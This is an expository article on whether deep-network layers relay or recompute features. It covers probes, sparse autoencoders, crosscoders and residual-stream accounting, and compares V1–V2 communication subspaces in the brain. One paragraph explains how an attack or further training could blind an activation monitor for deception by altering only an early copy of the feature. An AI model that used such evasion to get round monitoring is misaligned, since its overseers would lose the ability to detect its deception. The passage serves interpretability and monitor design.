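# Telling relayed information from recomputed information inside deep networks

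## What it means for a later layer to relay or to recompute

A deep neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, which later layers work on. Researchers often find the same fact about the input at several depths of a trained network. For instance, the activations of both layer 5 and layer 20 of a language model might show that a sentence is in French. The signal at layer 20 may have been relayed from layer 5, or some layer in between may have recomputed it from the words. In *Activation Transport Operators*, Szablewski and Masiak (2025) ask in nearly these terms whether a feature in a language model travelled from an earlier layer or arose anew from later computation. Neuroscientists have the same question about two brain areas that respond to the same stimulus.

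### Layers, features and the residual stream

In the simplest design, layer k computes h(k) = σ(W(k)·h(k−1) + b(k)), where h(k−1) is the vector of activations from the previous layer, W(k) is a matrix of weights, b(k) is a vector of constants, and σ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each number separately. Training sets W(k) and b(k). A common choice for σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication, and no layer could compute even a logical AND.

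A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations, often as a direction in the space of possible activation vectors. The further an activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, compares each direction to a slider that the layers can push up or down. Features differ from components, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines as the places where computation happens. A feature is a hypothesis about a variable that the model uses, and several components may help produce it.

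Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. Layers of the older kind replace the vector they receive, whereas a transformer layer adds to it, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + F(h(ℓ−1))

Here F is everything that layer ℓ computes. The final vector is therefore the token's original embedding plus the sum of what every layer added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. In its terms, a component "reads" from the stream by taking a linear projection of it and "writes" by adding its output to it.

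Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers do the writing. An attention head moves information from one token position to another. An MLP layer works on each position separately and can combine the features there. Beckmann gives an idealised example with the words "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head first carries a "Michael" feature to the position of the token "Jordan". An MLP layer there detects that both names are present and writes a "Michael Jordan" feature, which triggers stored associations such as "plays basketball". Another head then carries the result to the last position, where the model predicts the next word.

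Elhage and colleagues point out that information, once added, stays in its part of the stream unless another layer actively deletes it, and they saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this. The two name features at the "Jordan" position can therefore remain alongside the combined feature for many layers, and a late MLP layer whose output depends on whether the text is about Michael Jordan could use either the combined feature or the two name features. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a guide to building transformers by hand, describes a construction in which each layer writes only into components that are still zero, so every component receives its value once and all later layers have access to it.

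*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested how well a signal survives in trained models by adding a small vector to the residual stream at a tenth of the token positions and measuring the change at the end of the network. An added vector stays in the same coordinates, but later layers' additions obscure an early one, and attention carries some of its effect to positions where it wasn't added. An old signal can therefore still be present but faint, which is one reason a network might write the same feature twice.

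### Chains, skip connections and the data processing inequality

It is tempting to settle the matter by asking which layer "has the information". A theorem from information theory shows why this will not work. The mutual information I(X;Y) between two quantities is the average number of bits that knowledge of one provides about the other:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) · log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x)·p(y)) ]

It is zero when the two are independent. Suppose now that a network is a plain chain, in which each layer receives only the output of the layer before. Take an early layer E, a later layer L, and any quantity Y that depends on the input. Once E is known, L adds nothing about Y, so I(Y;L|E) = 0. The information that E and L together hold about Y can be split up in two ways:

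I(Y;E) + I(Y;L|E) = I(Y;L) + I(Y;E|L)

The second term on the left is zero and the last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(Y;E) ≥ I(Y;L), which is the data processing inequality. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied it to deep networks and concluded that, in a chain of layers, no higher layer can recover information about the input that a lower layer has lost. If an early layer passes on nothing but the finished feature, a later layer can get that feature only by relay.

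Skip connections carry activations past one or more layers, giving information other routes through a network. Lee and Bajić (2021), in *Analysis of Information Flow Through U-Nets*, studied a 23-layer network that outlines cell nuclei in microscope images. Four long skip connections link its early layers to late ones, the longest running from layer 1 to layer 20. Early in training, the measured information about the input increased from one layer to the next at the four layers where a skip connection rejoins the main path. This is consistent with the theorem, since those layers have a second source. Lee and Bajić also trained versions with some of the connections removed, and the results suggest that a network may not need every bypass it has. The version without the longest connection reached its best accuracy about as fast as the original, between 2,000 and 3,000 passes through the training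 data, while the version without the three longest had still not done so after 10,000.

In a transformer, each skip connection spans only one attention or MLP step. The whole residual stream, taken over all token positions, is therefore still a chain, and its contents after layer 5 determine everything that comes later. But a single feature is only a small part of that stream, which can also carry the inputs used to compute the feature. *Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a 337-million-parameter model with two residual streams, one that handles most of the computation and a separate one that preserves early states. Through the middle of the network, the preserved stream accounts for 6% of reads and 3% of writes, and the model returns to it near the end.

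In the strict sense of information theory, an ordinary transformer apparently keeps all of its input. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations in standard decoder-only transformers, which predict text from left to right. The result assumes random initial weights, smooth activation functions and ordinary gradient training, and it covers the complete activations of any layer. They also compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in six models and found no two alike. Their algorithm then recovered test prompts exactly from the activations of GPT-2 Small. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which addresses the same inversion problem, notes that the right answer is unique but hard to compute efficiently. If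 every layer holds the whole prompt, finding information at layer 20 does not show how it got there.

The accessibility of information changes from layer to layer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, since unlimited computation could decrypt it, yet it is useless to most readers. They define information relative to a family V of permitted predictors, as the reduction in prediction error that the best member of V achieves when given the data. If V contains only linear predictors, this is the variance that a linear regression explains. Layers can and do create usable information in this sense. When a feature becomes readable at layer 5, that layer has put information already present in the input into a convenient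 form. A later layer that uses this form can take it from layer 5 or compute it again.

### Two counterfactual questions

If the earlier copy and the ingredients disagreed, a later layer that relays would use the copy, while one that recomputes would use the ingredients. Let a be the value of the earlier copy, x the ingredients, and B = g(a, x) the later feature. In a normal run, a = f(x), where f is the computation the early layer performs.

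- If the earlier copy changed and the ingredients did not, would the later feature follow? That is, with x left alone and a moved to some other value a′, does B move to a′?
- If the ingredients changed and the earlier copy did not, would the later feature follow? That is, with x replaced by x′ and a held at its old value f(x), does B move to f(x′)?

If a later layer relays a feature, its version of the feature, B, changes when the earlier copy is changed, but not when the ingredients are changed and the earlier copy is held fixed. If the layer recomputes the feature from the ingredients, B changes in the second case but not the first. The earlier copy has to be held fixed in the second test because changing the input normally changes both the ingredients and the earlier copy. B would then change under either account, and the experimenter couldn't tell which route the information took.

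Both questions are necessary because a network can depend on both sources. It might use the earlier copy as an initial estimate and correct it from the ingredients, or it might add the two together, in which case B would change by only part of the full amount each time. The answers can also differ between inputs, or depend on whether the change switches the feature on or off.

Relay comes in two forms. In passive relay, the early layer's write stays in the stream and the later reader picks it up directly. In refresh, an intermediate component reads the earlier copy and writes it again, perhaps more strongly or at another token position. A refreshed feature still counts as relay because its value comes from the earlier copy, even though, say, layer 12 wrote the vector found at layer 20. Changing the old copy after layer 12 has read it does not alter the new one.

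For whole layers there is a precise measure of a similar dependence. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, split the update that a later layer j writes into two parts. Write u(i) and u(j) for the updates of an earlier layer i and of layer j, each as a function of the stream h that enters it. Then u(j)(h) is what layer j would add if layer i had written nothing, and the remainder is

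δ = u(j)(h + u(i)(h)) − u(j)(h)

If δ is zero, layer j's update does not depend on what the earlier layer wrote. Kim and Lim computed δ for neighbouring layers in seven language models at different stages of training. On average, δ was between 0.30 and 0.43 times as large as layer j's actual update at the earliest stage available for each model, and between 0.52 and 0.80 times as large by the end of training. These ratios are not shares of the update, because δ and the rest of the update can point in partly opposite directions. Subtracting δ from the stream also harmed the models' predictions more than subtracting a random vector of the same length. Later layers in trained transformers therefore depend heavily on what their neighbours wrote. These results do not show how a layer obtained any particular feature, since it can rely on its neighbour for one feature and derive another from the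 ingredients.

### Four networks that behave alike

An invented example shows the difficulty precisely. The input consists of two independent fair bits, x1 and x2. An early layer computes the feature A = x1 AND x2, and the stream then carries x1, x2 and A, much as it carries "Michael", "Jordan" and "Michael Jordan" in Beckmann's case. A later layer writes a feature B by one of four rules, and each of the four example networks is named after its rule.

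- **Relay:** B = A.
- **Recompute:** B = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).
- **Either-route:** B is the larger of A and ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).
- **Both-routes:** B is the product of A and ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

A network layer can compute AND as ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). The sum inside the brackets is −1, 0, 0 or 1 for the four possible inputs, and ReLU turns the −1 into 0.

| x1 | x2 | A | ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | B, relay | B, recompute | B, either-route | B, both-routes |
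|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a normal run, B equals A in every row of every network, because A and the recomputed value are the same bit, and taking the larger of two equal bits or multiplying them gives that same bit. On bits, the either-route rule equals A + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1 − A) and the both-routes rule equals ReLU(x1 + x2 + A − 2), so one small MLP layer can implement any of the four rules.

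Since x1, x2, A and B take the same values with the same frequencies in all four networks, every statistic computed from them is also the same, including correlations, the accuracy of any decoder and mutual information. More runs would not help tell the networks apart. The measure of Xu and colleagues, for example, detects the early layer's work. The best linear prediction of the AND from the two bits alone is (x1 + x2)/2 − 1/4, which explains two thirds of its variance, and once A is in the stream a linear reader can explain all of it. (The mutual information is 0.81 bits both before and after.) But this gain in readability is the same in all four networks, whether or not the later layer uses A.

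Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020) met the same obstacle in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, a general theory of message-passing networks written with the brain in mind. They call one signal "derived" from another if it adds nothing about the message once the other is known. By that test, B is derived equally from A and from the pair x1 and x2 in each of the four networks. They also note that a system may contain redundancy without using it. In one system they construct, a node could compute its output from signals that the experimenter records, but it uses a hidden signal with the same content. Destroying the hidden signal would change the output, but they think methods based on observation alone would probably never reveal this dependence.

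The example deliberately leaves out noise. In a real network or a brain, the earlier copy may carry small errors of its own. Observing the same errors in the later feature would be evidence of relay, even without an intervention, but the evidence would be weaker if a third source could have caused the errors in both places. Without noise, the four rules disagree only for combinations such as x1 = x2 = 1 with A = 0, which never occur unless someone intervenes on the network to create them.

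### Why the route matters

The difference between relaying and recomputing matters even if the networks behave alike on every normal input, because people often edit networks, suppress features, remove layers and build monitors that depend on particular activations. Szablewski and Masiak say that studying how features move could help protect against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and help detect and correct mistakes early.

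A monitor might watch an early layer for a feature such as an intention to deceive. On normal runs, it works equally well whether later layers relay the feature or recompute it. But if they recompute it, an attack or further training against the monitor can alter only the early copy, which stops the monitor from detecting the feature without changing the model's behaviour. With relay, hiding the early copy would also remove the feature from the later layers that act on it.

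Whether later layers relay or recompute a feature also matters for editing. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for locating and changing facts inside transformers, notes that the field has settled on describing modules as reading from and writing to a shared stream. An editor who corrects a feature at layer 5 needs the later layers to read the corrected version. If they instead recompute the feature from its original inputs, the old value reappears in those layers. Explanations of the model can fail for the same reason. A diagram with an arrow from A to B correctly predicts every normal run of the recompute network, but it is false because B recomputes the value instead of reading it from A.

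Deleting layers that seem to be duplicates to save computation can harm a model's predictions more than deleting dissimilar ones. Kim and Lim tested this on Amber-7B, a language model with 32 layers, and measured perplexity (how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). The intact model scored 11.0. Removing the two neighbouring layers with the most similar representations raised perplexity to 55.7, while removing the two with the least similar raised it only to 26.9. In the smaller Pythia models, similarity was a much better guide to which layers could be safely removed.

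## Finding a feature at two depths and adding up who wrote it

To tell whether a later layer relayed a feature or recomputed it, a researcher first has to find the feature at both depths, usually with classifiers trained on each layer or dictionaries of feature directions. Once the feature has a direction, the researcher can calculate exactly how much each layer contributed along it, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream.

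### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a weighted sum of one layer's activations. Experimenters train a separate probe on each layer and compare the probes' accuracy on new examples. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, did this for 25 language models and six languages. They trained probes to predict a word's inflection (such as past tense or plural) and its lexeme (the base word, such as "walk" for "walked") from the residual stream at that word. In English, the probes identified the inflection with about 90 to 100% accuracy at every layer. Accuracy for the lexeme began at 80 to 100% and fell with depth, most steeply in Turkish, from 95% to 25%.

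A probe can also score well by memorising its training words. Li and Subramani therefore assigned each word form a random label, trained control probes on those labels, and subtracted their accuracy from that of the real probes. The difference was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection but close to zero for the lexeme, so the high early scores for the lexeme are weak evidence of how the models organise words.

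Inflection that is readable at every layer could have been relayed or recomputed. An early layer could have written a past-tense feature that stayed in the stream, or later layers could have recomputed it from what remained of the word. Equal accuracy doesn't show that two layers use the same direction, because each probe learns its own. Li and Subramani also probed the outputs of attention heads separately from the stream. In the middle layers, probes identified the lexeme with only about 20 to 40% accuracy from these outputs, compared with 60 to 90% from the stream. So attention doesn't seem to keep the word's identity readable there, though MLP layers could still be rewriting it.

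### Matching directions between layers

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u|·|v|)

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are usually close to perpendicular, so even a modest cosine can be meaningful.

The directions often come from a sparse autoencoder, a trained dictionary that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few feature directions:

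h ≈ b + z1·d1 + z2·d2 + …

The directions d1, d2 and so on are fixed after training, but the strengths z1, z2 and so on depend on the input, and nearly all are zero on any one token. Researchers usually train one dictionary per layer and then search the next layer's dictionary for the direction closest to each feature.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) set the threshold for a match at a cosine of 0.3, about three times the average for random pairs. In GPT2-Small, 86.8% of first-layer features had no match in the second layer, but only 16.0% of second-layer features had no match in the third. At later steps, 60 to 70% of features persisted. In Gemma-2-2B, the unmatched share was 82.8% at the first step, 51.9% at the second, and under 5% in later layers. Cho and colleagues link the low early match rate to attention, since the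 first layer mostly encodes the token itself, before information from other positions arrives.

They also compared whole dictionaries by measuring how well the 50 main dimensions of each lined up between neighbouring layers. In GPT2-Small the alignment was 0.26 at the first step and above 0.9 afterwards. In Gemma-2-2B it was 0.23 at the first step and averaged only 0.51 from layer 5 onwards, even though almost every individual feature in those layers had a match. How persistent the features look therefore depends on the measure.

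Features that respond to a single token in the vocabulary persisted 2.7 times as strongly as the others. Later components need not have relayed them. Cho and colleagues found that the directions of these features had an average cosine of 0.67 with the embedding of their token, which is in the stream from the start.

A missing match is also weak evidence that a feature has disappeared. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that two dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. So some failures to match across layers may come from how the dictionaries were trained.

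### One dictionary for all layers

Matching becomes unnecessary if every layer shares a dictionary. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of all layers, treating the vector from each layer as a separate training example. A feature then has the same direction at every layer, so one can look up where it is active. They applied the method to Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The main dictionaries had 64 times as many features as the stream has dimensions, and at most 32 could be active on each vector.

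Lawson and colleagues found that, on a given token, a feature was often active at just one layer, and that layer varied from token to token. They had expected features to become active at some layer and stay active in later ones, because the residual stream preserves what layers add to it.

They measured this by treating a feature's activity as a distribution over layers and computing its variance. Suppose one feature is active only at layer 4 on half its tokens and only at layer 8 on the rest. Its variance is 4 over all tokens but 0 on any single token. A second feature, equally active at each of layers 4 to 8 on every token, has a variance of 2 in both cases. The real features were much more like the first. Over 10 million tokens, the variance on a single token was about 1 to 10% of the variance for the same feature over all its tokens. The variance for a feature over all its tokens was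 in turn 54 to 88% of the total variance over all features. This share broadly increased with model size, as did the similarity between the activations of neighbouring layers.

Lawson and colleagues found a similar overall pattern after applying the tuned lens, a set of learned maps that translate each layer's activations into the last layer's format. Features became more spread out over layers on single tokens, but the spread over all tokens fell to between 37 and 41% of the total. The main explanation is therefore not a change in feature direction that these maps can undo, which could make a shared dictionary represent one feature as several.

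The limit of 32 active features may partly explain why some features are active at only one layer. If later layers write more strongly, a feature written once at layer 5 can drop out of the top 32 by layer 10 even though its contribution is still in the residual stream. A feature can therefore be active at only one layer without the next layer having erased it.

### Preservation and composition scores

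Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, computed scores whose names suggest a more direct answer. They studied three sizes of Qwen3 (4, 8 and 14 billion parameters), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma3-12B, using ten school mathematics questions from the GSM8K test set. For each attention head, they recorded the length of its output vector at each generated token. For each pair of heads, they then measured how much information the two lengths at one token carry about the two lengths at the next.

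The preservation score measures information that two heads share at one token and still share at the next. The composition score measures information available only from the two heads together, at both tokens. In Qwen3-8B, heads that scored higher on composition were concentrated in the middle layers, while heads that scored higher on preservation were more common in the outer layers. The other models showed the same general pattern. In Gemma3-12B, removing composition heads reduced accuracy most and removing preservation heads reduced it least.

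However, the scores track a head across generated tokens, not a feature across layers. The length of an output vector also doesn't indicate which features it contains. A head with a high preservation score may relay nothing to later layers, so we can learn little from these results about whether any particular feature is relayed.

### Merging copies into one feature

A shared dictionary can also let a feature point in a different direction at each layer. This is the idea of the crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced. It reads the activations of all layers at once, computes one list of feature strengths f, and reconstructs every layer from that list:

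f = ReLU( Σ E(ℓ)·h(ℓ) + b )

h(ℓ) ≈ D(ℓ)·f + c(ℓ)

Each layer has its own matrices E(ℓ) and D(ℓ), but all layers share f, so two copies count as one feature if they are active on the same inputs. Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two features that persist through five layers and combine into a third partway up. Separate dictionaries would contain 13 features, with many arrows between the copies, while an ideal crosscoder would contain three.

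In an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that most crosscoder features were strongest at one layer and faded, often gradually, on either side. The features' directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they drifted substantially even where a feature remained strong. The researchers concluded that these features were "not simply passively relayed via residual connections".

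The number of layers a crosscoder feature spans is uncertain. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight layers of four language models. The average feature spanned more than seven layers when judged by the size of its output weights. They then hid one layer at a time from the crosscoder and measured how much each feature's strength changed. By this test, the average feature depended on only about two layers. Hiding random layers during training and having the layers partly share weights together roughly doubled that number. But hiding a layer changes only the crosscoder's input, not the language model's computation. The test therefore identifies the layers from which the crosscoder reads a feature, which may not be the layers the model uses to produce it.

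The cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*, imitates the MLP layers themselves. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

y(ℓ) ≈ Σ D(k→ℓ)·a(k), summed over all layers k ≤ ℓ

Here y(ℓ) is the real MLP output at layer ℓ, and a(k) holds the strengths of the features read at layer k. Replacing all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with the largest transcoder left the most likely next token unchanged for 50% of test prompts. This replacement makes the diagram of the computation much simpler, since one feature at layer 5 can account for what the MLPs write at layers 9 and 14.

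This simplification assumes an answer to whether the later layer relays the feature or recomputes it. In all four example networks, the early feature A and the later feature B are equal on every normal input, so a crosscoder can represent them as a single feature. A cross-layer transcoder can also produce B from a feature read at the early layer. Its reconstruction will be perfect even for the recompute network, where the later layer computed B from x1 and x2.

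Training also favours merging the two features. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the penalty on a feature of strength a is proportional to tanh(c·n·a), where c is a constant and n is the length of the vector formed by concatenating the feature's output directions. Two separate features with outputs of length 1 have a total penalty proportional to 2·tanh(c·a). One merged feature has n = √2, so its penalty is proportional to tanh(√2·c·a), which is at most 71% as large.

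The opposite error can also occur, making real dependence on an earlier result look like direct computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a small hand-built network that computes a logical function in two steps, with the second layer using the first layer's results. The trained transcoder produced the right outputs but replaced the two steps with separate single steps from the input. In language models, transcoders trained with and without the cross-layer connections sometimes gave sharply different explanations of the same behaviour.

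Lindsey and colleagues warn that the causal description from a merged feature probably differs from that of the model. Barez and colleagues cite crosscoder work as a sign that some features keep a consistent form through the network "rather than being recomputed at each layer". A crosscoder can support the claim that a feature keeps a consistent form, but showing that it isn't recomputed requires other evidence, because a feature recomputed at every layer would be active on the same inputs and would also merge.

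### The sum of writes along a direction

The residual stream allows a more exact kind of accounting. Let d be the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, and let w(ℓ) be everything that the attention heads and MLP of layer ℓ add at one token position. For an earlier layer E and a later layer L,

d·h(L) = d·h(E) + Σ d·w(ℓ), summed over layers E+1 to L

The later value along d exactly equals the earlier value plus every write in between, because the stream is a running sum. One can divide each w(ℓ) further into the contributions of single attention heads and MLP neurons. It helps to measure all values relative to a similar input without the feature, so that zero means the feature is absent.

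Suppose that a feature has a value of 3 at layer 5 and 8 at layer 20, and that only layers 9 and 14 write along its direction in between. Here are two possible histories:

| | Value after layer 5 | Layer 9 writes | Layer 14 writes | Value at layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried and increased | 3 | 0 | +5 | 8 |
| Erased and rewritten | 3 | −3 | +8 | 8 |

In the first history, 3 of the 8 units are carried and 5 are new, while in the second all 8 are new. The endpoints differ by 5 in both histories, so the erasure is visible only in the separate writes. Even there, an erasure within a single layer can go unnoticed. If some neurons of layer 14 wrote −3 and others wrote +8, the layer's total would be +5, as in the first history.

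The 5 new units in the first history could have come from a refresh, in which layer 14 reads the 3 units already there and adds five thirds of that amount. They may instead have come from a recomputation, in which layer 14 writes 5 whenever it detects the ingredients. Both rules give the same number on normal inputs. If someone set the earlier copy to zero just after layer 5, the value at layer 20 would be 0 with the refresh and 5 with the recomputation, which is why researchers remove features to test their effect.

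The second history could be a recomputation or a refresh, even though nothing of the original 3 units remains along d. Layer 9 could have moved the feature to another direction while erasing it from d, and layer 14 could then have read it there and written 8 units back along d, which would be a refresh. In that case, setting the copy to zero after layer 5 would leave 0 at layer 20. If layer 14 had used the ingredients instead, 8 would remain. Both values assume that layer 9 subtracts whatever value is present along d.

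The sum also covers only one token position. When an attention head brings in a feature from an earlier word, as in the "Michael Jordan" example, the sum counts the head's contribution as a new write even though the head relayed the feature.

Real features that build up gradually pose the same problem. Lindsey and colleagues note that one layer might produce a feature and the next amplify it, or that several layers might each compute a share of it in parallel. They also trained a crosscoder to compare the stream before an MLP layer with what the MLP adds. Some features were present only before the MLP, some only in its output, and some in both. The shared features' directions before the MLP and in its output were only weakly related. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLP layers relay many features along a different axis without otherwise changing them, which would be a refresh. But the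 stream entering the MLP may also contain the information needed to compute the feature, and an MLP that recomputed it from that information would also produce a shared feature.

Zhang and colleagues examined what each layer of Qwen3-8B writes to the stream. The outer layers tended to add vectors that pointed in the same direction as each other, while the middle layers added more that were perpendicular or opposed. The researchers also trained probes on each layer's write, rather than on the stream, to recognise patterns such as ABBA in "cat dog dog cat", then tested them on sequences made from entirely different words. Probes on the middle layers' writes transferred best. This is better evidence that a layer writes the pattern than an ordinary probe gives, since an ordinary probe can succeed by detecting information that an earlier layer wrote. It still doesn't show what the layer read to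 produce the pattern.

### Normalization and drifting directions

In most language models, a normalization step rescales the whole stream vector to a standard size before each attention or MLP layer reads it. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023) reports that in GPT2-XL the length of this vector grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. At that rate it almost doubles over 15 layers. The 3 units carried from layer 5 would then have about as much effect at layer 20 as 1.6 units had at layer 5. To keep its original strength relative to the rest of the stream, the feature would have to grow to 5.8 units, so more than half of the 5 new units in the first history might only offset the stream's growth.

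Heimersheim and Turner favor the explanation that the stream grows because old features are hard to cancel but easy to overshadow. To remove 3 units of a feature, a layer has to write exactly −3, but it receives only the rescaled stream and must estimate the original size. Layers can avoid this problem by writing newer features more strongly. If they are right, complete erasure should be less common than gradual fading. They add that a model may learn to predict the scale well enough to delete some features, which could explain why the stream shrinks at certain layers in a few models.

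Normalization also makes it harder to divide credit among the writes. It divides the stream by a number that depends on everything in the stream, so removing one write changes the effective strength of all the others. Ameisen and colleagues freeze this divisor at its value from the original run, so the contributions add up again. Barez and colleagues point out that the frozen calculation no longer represents the model accurately if an intervention would have changed the divisor substantially.

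A change in the feature's direction between layers causes a different error. Suppose the feature points along d5 at layer 5 and along d20 at layer 20, with a cosine of 0.3 between them, just enough for Cho and colleagues to count them as a match. The 3 units along d5 then amount to only 0.9 units along d20. If the later value is 8, the sum along d20 assigns the other 7.1 to later writes or to unrelated contents of the early stream. The sum is still correct, but part of what it counts as new may be the old feature, which a layer in between has read and rewritten in a new direction. Unlike a single fixed direction, a learned map from layer 5 to layer 20 can follow this change.

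## Communication subspaces between brain areas

Neuroscientists also fit learned maps from the activity of one brain area to the activity of another. Their data are poorer than data from an artificial network, because they record only a sample of the neurons in each area and can't list everything that one area sends to the other. But brains, unlike the four example networks, are noisy. A brain area responds a little differently each time an animal sees the same image, so researchers can check whether the fluctuations in one area reappear in another.

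Researchers usually identify a communication subspace with reduced-rank regression, which predicts the activity of a target population from a few dimensions of a source population's activity. Those dimensions form the subspace.

### Reduced-rank regression

Suppose an experimenter shows an animal the same image hundreds of times while recording p neurons in the source area and q neurons in the target area. Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced rank regression for neural communication*, explain how to fit and interpret the map. The procedure has four steps:

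1. Average each neuron's spike count over all repetitions, separately for each moment after the image appears, and subtract this average. The matrices X (source) and Y (target) now contain only departures from the usual response, with one row per time bin and one column per neuron.
2. Find the p × q matrix of weights B that predicts Y from X with the smallest squared error.
3. Restrict the rank of the weights to some small number m, so that every target neuron's weights are a mixture of the same m patterns.
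4. Choose m by cross-validation. Fit the weights on nine tenths of the data, test them on the remaining tenth, and repeat until every tenth has served as the test. A common rule is to take the smallest m whose accuracy is within one standard error of the best.

The solutions to the second and third steps are

B = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

B(m) = B·V·Vᵀ

where the columns of V are the m main patterns of variation (the principal components) in the predictions X·B. The columns of B·V are the predictive dimensions of the source. Any source activity perpendicular to all of them leaves the prediction unchanged, and neuroscientists call those directions private. With 111 source neurons and 37 target neurons, the full matrix B has 4,107 weights, while a rank-2 version has fewer than 300 free parameters and is much less likely to fit accidents of the data.

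The third step uses the predictions instead of keeping the largest weights, because a large weight on a pattern that hardly varies explains little. In one of Wu and Pillow's examples, the first of two source patterns has twice the weight of the second, but the second has nine times the variance. The variance a pattern explains is proportional to its squared weight times its own variance, so the first pattern explains 4/9 as much as the second, and a rank-1 fit keeps the second.

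Both areas respond to the image, so their raw activity would rise and fall together even if they had no connection. Subtracting the average removes this most obvious common cause, but it also removes most of what the areas represent about the image. The fit then describes only how their activity fluctuates around the average. Wu and Pillow don't think there is one correct choice. They consider the subtraction appropriate if information about the image reaches the target without passing through the source. If the source has to pass that information on, the subtraction discards part of what the experimenter wants to measure.

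### Recordings from V1 and V2

João Semedo and colleagues introduced the communication subspace in a 2019 study of V1 and V2, two strongly connected areas of the visual cortex. Semedo's doctoral thesis, *Inter-area communication in the brain* (2018), describes the same work in detail. The data came from three anaesthetised macaques, with a 96-electrode array in V1 and movable electrodes in the input layers of V2. The animals viewed drifting gratings at eight orientations, each shown 400 times for 1.28 seconds. The researchers counted spikes in 100-millisecond bins and analysed each orientation separately in each of five recording sessions, which gave 40 data sets.

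For comparison, they set aside some of the V1 neurons as a second target and matched them to the V2 neurons in number and firing rate. The other V1 neurons were the source for both targets. The averages over all data sets were:

| Target | Variance predicted by a single source neuron | Variance predicted by the source population | Predictive dimensions | Dimensions of the target's own shared activity |
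|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | 1.35% | 15.2% | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Other V1 neurons | 1.11% | 12.9% | 3.5 | 3.7 |

V1 activity predicted V2 and the V1 target about equally well, but it predicted V2 through fewer dimensions. V2 had more dimensions of shared activity than the V1 target, so simpler activity in V2 doesn't explain the difference. Predicting the V1 target took about as many dimensions as the target's activity allowed. The V1 patterns that best predicted V2 also differed from the largest fluctuations shared among V1 neurons. Interactions between V1 and V2 were similarly low-dimensional when the animals viewed more natural images, as were interactions between V1 and another visual area, V4, in awake monkeys.

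These dimension counts depend on the amount of data and the fitting method. With 100 repetitions instead of 400, the method found only about one predictive dimension for either target, and Semedo expects that more data would have widened the gap between the two targets. Wu and Pillow reanalysed one session with a penalty on large weights, a standard protection against overfitting. Accuracy peaked by rank 4 without the penalty but kept improving up to rank 7 with it.

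The predicted share can be as low as 15% even for an area that receives much of its input from V1, because experimenters record only a small sample of the source neurons. Semedo simulated a source population that completely determined the target's activity, with no added noise, and then hid most of the source neurons. Regression predicted 28% of the target's variance when 100 of 500 source neurons were visible, and 11% when 100 of 5,000 were visible.

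Semedo also checked that the fit depended on events within single trials by pairing V1 activity from one repetition with V2 activity from another, at the same moment after the grating appeared. Prediction accuracy for V2 activity fell to zero. The two areas therefore fluctuate together from trial to trial, but this test doesn't show why.

### Noise as a tracer

Suppose the source and the target both represent the orientation of a grating, which is the same on every trial. After subtraction of the averages, let a be the fluctuation of this feature in the source and b its fluctuation in the target. The source has private noise n₁ and the target adds its own noise n₂. The two are independent, and each has a variance of 1. The share of the target's variance that the source predicts is

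R² = cov(a, b)² / (var(a)·var(b))

In the source, a = n₁. If the target relays the feature, b = a + n₂. Then a and b have variances of 1 and 2 and a covariance of 1, so R² is 0.5. If the target recomputes the feature from the image, b = n₂, which is uncorrelated with a, so R² is 0.

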